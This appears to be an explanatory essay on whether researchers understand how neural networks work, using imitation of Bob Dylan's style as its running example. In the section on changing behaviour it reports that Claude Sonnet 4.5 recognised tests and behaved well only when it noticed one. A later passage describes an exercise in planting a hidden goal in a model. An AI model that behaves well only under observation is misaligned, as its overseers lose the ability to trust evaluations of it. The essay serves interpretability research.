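To pass the prediction test for Dylan, a researcher might take 200 new requests and write down in advance which songs will contain biblical images, which words will end the lines, and which small changes to a request will make the song stop sounding like him. The researcher would have to predict these more accurately than a fan who has read a thousand of the model's songs but never looked at its activations. Otherwise, the predictions might not depend on any knowledge of the model's internals.

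Knowing how a network works inside would be valuable because its past behaviour can be a poor guide to its future behaviour. Russell's group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. On the usual Elo scale, the best human would be expected to win about one game in 300 against them. Yet an average player could beat the programs with a legal but unusual style of play that wouldn't trouble a human opponent.

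To pass the change test, a change should stop the model from imitating Dylan but leave it able to write like Woody Guthrie or Leonard Cohen, rhyme as well as before and answer questions about Dylan's albums. The imitation also shouldn't come back after a little retraining on unrelated text.

The research lab Transluce came close to making a clean change to a much simpler behaviour. A small Llama model had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about AI. Some of the model's strongest activations at the time had previously been associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. The same suppression would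 probably harm answers about dates, so it is a correction for only one kind of question.

Researchers can also change a behaviour that they barely understand. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers didn't want) had dropped to 0 per cent on existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the case as evidence that partial understanding can be useful. Successfully changing a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than successfully predicting it.

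The rebuilding test is the hardest. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, imagine an intermediate language for describing how trained networks work. If it were good enough, engineers could use it to write a capable network without training one. To pass the test, they would have to write the ability to imitate Dylan into a model that had not been trained on his songs or those of his imitators, and listeners would have to find its songs as convincing as the original model's. The restriction matters because a model already trained on Dylan could imitate him given only his name.

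Researchers understand little about musical imitation by the standard of these tests. Steering YuE2 towards a genre worked in 133 of 150 songs, according to one judge, but steering towards individual composers was much less reliable, so the test of change is only partly met. The rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a 70 per cent success rate, let researchers predict something about how the model will finish a couplet, but not how it will imitate a particular person. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit is the closest to a rebuilt behaviour, but researchers only isolated the circuit after training had produced its weights.

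The claim that the internal principles are not understood is accurate for imitating a musician's style. Researchers already understand more about some narrower abilities, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI regulation. The letter said that advocates of safety rules often mention the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Its signers included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. The firm repeated the claim to the UK Parliament.

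The letter didn't specify the advancements but said that they ensured the integrity of open-source models, so the authors may have reasoned that anyone can inspect a model whose weights are public. But Russell had already distinguished inspecting a model from understanding it. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues were still working out what the features of a one-layer model meant.

Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. Both accounts of the episode come from critics of the firm, but the most telling evidence comes from the claim's supporters. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same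 claim at a Senate forum, later conceded that it was untrue. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey published more than a year after the letter, describes problems that were still unsolved. Its co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

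Critics can also set the standard for understanding very high. The book's website compares language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained every number in it. The website says interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that, though it notes that this figure was not calculated. Explaining every number is a reasonable standard for a program that people wrote by hand, but it may be the wrong one for a trained network, because individual numbers in the residual stream need not represent anything even if the network as a whole has a clear explanation.

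### Whether a complete account is achievable

Amodei, the most prominent optimist, would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will provide an "MRI for AI", a scan that can diagnose a wide range of problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei bases his case on recent progress. Researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent, a category that surely includes some of Dylan's early songs. They then began to connect features into circuits. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. He also thinks there are millions of circuits. Researchers have found only a few, by hand, and he expects automation to speed this up.

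The 3 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the number of features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder's list. Amodei's forecast is also about diagnosis, which is a more modest goal than a complete account of how a model works. Diagnosis can succeed without such an account, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how the patient composes a song.

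Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also hoped to reverse-engineer networks nearly completely. By late 2025 it had dropped this as its main goal, a change Nanda described in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The team gives several reasons. Features can be in superposition across layers as well as within one. Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". Self-repair makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Models now sample long chains of text and call other software, so a complete account would have to cover much more than one pass through the network. Models designed to be interpretable still seem too expensive to compete with ordinary ones. These reasons are more persuasive than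 a general appeal to complexity because researchers have actually met these obstacles. They are not proof, and the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment.

The team wants researchers to choose a measurable task tied to a practical goal, try the simplest method first, and judge methods by how well they do the task. Under this approach, someone who wanted to stop a model from imitating living songwriters would start with a prompt or a probe, and might never learn how the imitation works. The team regrets judging its autoencoders in 2024 mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used at a time, because it didn't know how useful an autoencoder with a given reconstruction error would be.

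One objection to the pragmatic view is that important science rarely begins with a known application. In a reply published with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later essay, says the pragmatic view is appealing but "quietly broken".

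The team's best answer is to test understanding with a task. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The same approach could work for style. One group could train a model to imitate an invented songwriter with a few odd habits, and another could try to identify those habits from the model's activations, without reading any of its songs. The team also warns that a method can do well on a task for the wrong reasons. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic lie.

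### Whether an explanation would fit in a person's head

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that more time would help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers want an explanation that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

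Interpretability research has also had disappointing results. In one study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

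Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. They don't discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic published the same year, or the two heads in Llama that separate research groups linked to arithmetic. Their argument about length assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole model, but one sentence can explain how a telephone directory works without listing its entries. If a model imitates Dylan using a short procedure that draws on long lists of words, images and rhymes, a person could understand the procedure and look up the lists. Their argument holds if the model instead relies on thousands of special cases with no procedure in common.

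The evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for addition is fairly compact, but no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during".

The size of a model's file also doesn't determine how hard the model is to explain. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a study in which as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights could be predicted from the other 5 per cent. Even if this held for a terabyte of weights, the remaining 50 gigabytes would still be too much for anyone to read. Lillicrap and Kording note that researchers have compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters without making them understandable.

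Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule. They favour methods that treat patterns across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers also use such patterns to steer music models towards a style. Lillicrap and Kording question this kind of analogy. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past states soon stop mattering, but neither brain cells nor the neurons of a trained network are interchangeable.

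### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining a network by its architecture, its loss and its learning rule, which together fit into a few pages of code. Most of the rest, they argue, comes from the world and is too irregular to summarize. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No short principle implies all of these facts.

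Games illustrate the problem. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following just three rules. Go has an estimated 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and there is no known short set of rules for playing it well. A discovery that halved the number of remaining games would be nearly useless, since it would take about 5,300 such discoveries to narrow them down to one.

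However, the number of games is a poor measure of difficulty. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and a player can win from any winnable position by following one short rule, however large the heaps are. Go is hard to explain because nobody has found such a rule for it, and nobody has found one for imitating Dylan either. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a trained image classifier, which they say would be far easier than understanding a brain.

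Their proposal explains why a model can imitate Dylan at all, and suggests that it will imitate a songwriter with many songs in the training text better than an obscure one. It also suggests that retraining the model without his songs and those of his followers would prevent the imitation, though at great expense.

It even passes the rebuilding test in a sense, because anyone with the code, the data and enough computers could train another model that imitates Dylan. But they could do this without knowing how either model does it. Even with the same training method, the second model could arrange the ability differently if it started from different random weights.
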